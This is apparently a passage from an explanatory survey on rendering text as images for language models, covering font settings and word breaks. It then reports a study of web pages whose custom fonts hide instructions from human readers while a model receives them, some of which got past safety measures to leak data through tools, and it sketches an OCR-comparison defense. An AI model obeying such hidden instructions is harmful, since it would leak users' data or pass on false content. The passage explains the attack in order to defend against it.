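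Other drawing choices matter as well. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to search for the best combination of font, size, spacing and other settings. The combination it found averaged 45.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 40.9 for a random combination with a similar compression ratio. *When Vision Fails* notes that when text doesn't fit into one picture, a break can fall inside a word, and the model then loses the neighbouring letters that would have helped it read the word. Boucher and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish their drawing method along with the model.

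Web pages can also use fonts to deceive readers deliberately, because a page can supply its own font and that font can draw a code point as a different letter. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, studied web pages whose fonts displayed something other than the stored text, so that a language model received instructions the reader couldn't see. They tested whether models would pass on malicious content or leak sensitive data through connected tools. Some of the hidden instructions got past the models' safety measures, and success rates depended on the wording and on how sensitive the data was.

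Suppose such a page stores "The valve is now safe" but displays "The valve is not safe". A model gets the wrong message if it receives the stored text or a picture of that text drawn in the compressor's own font. Only a picture drawn in the page's font shows the warning that a person would see.

A system could look for this kind of deception by running OCR on the displayed page and comparing the result with the stored text. It would have to ignore ordinary look-alikes and tolerate some OCR errors. If it allowed a few mismatched words per page, it would catch a font that disguised whole paragraphs, but it could miss one that changed only "now" to "not".
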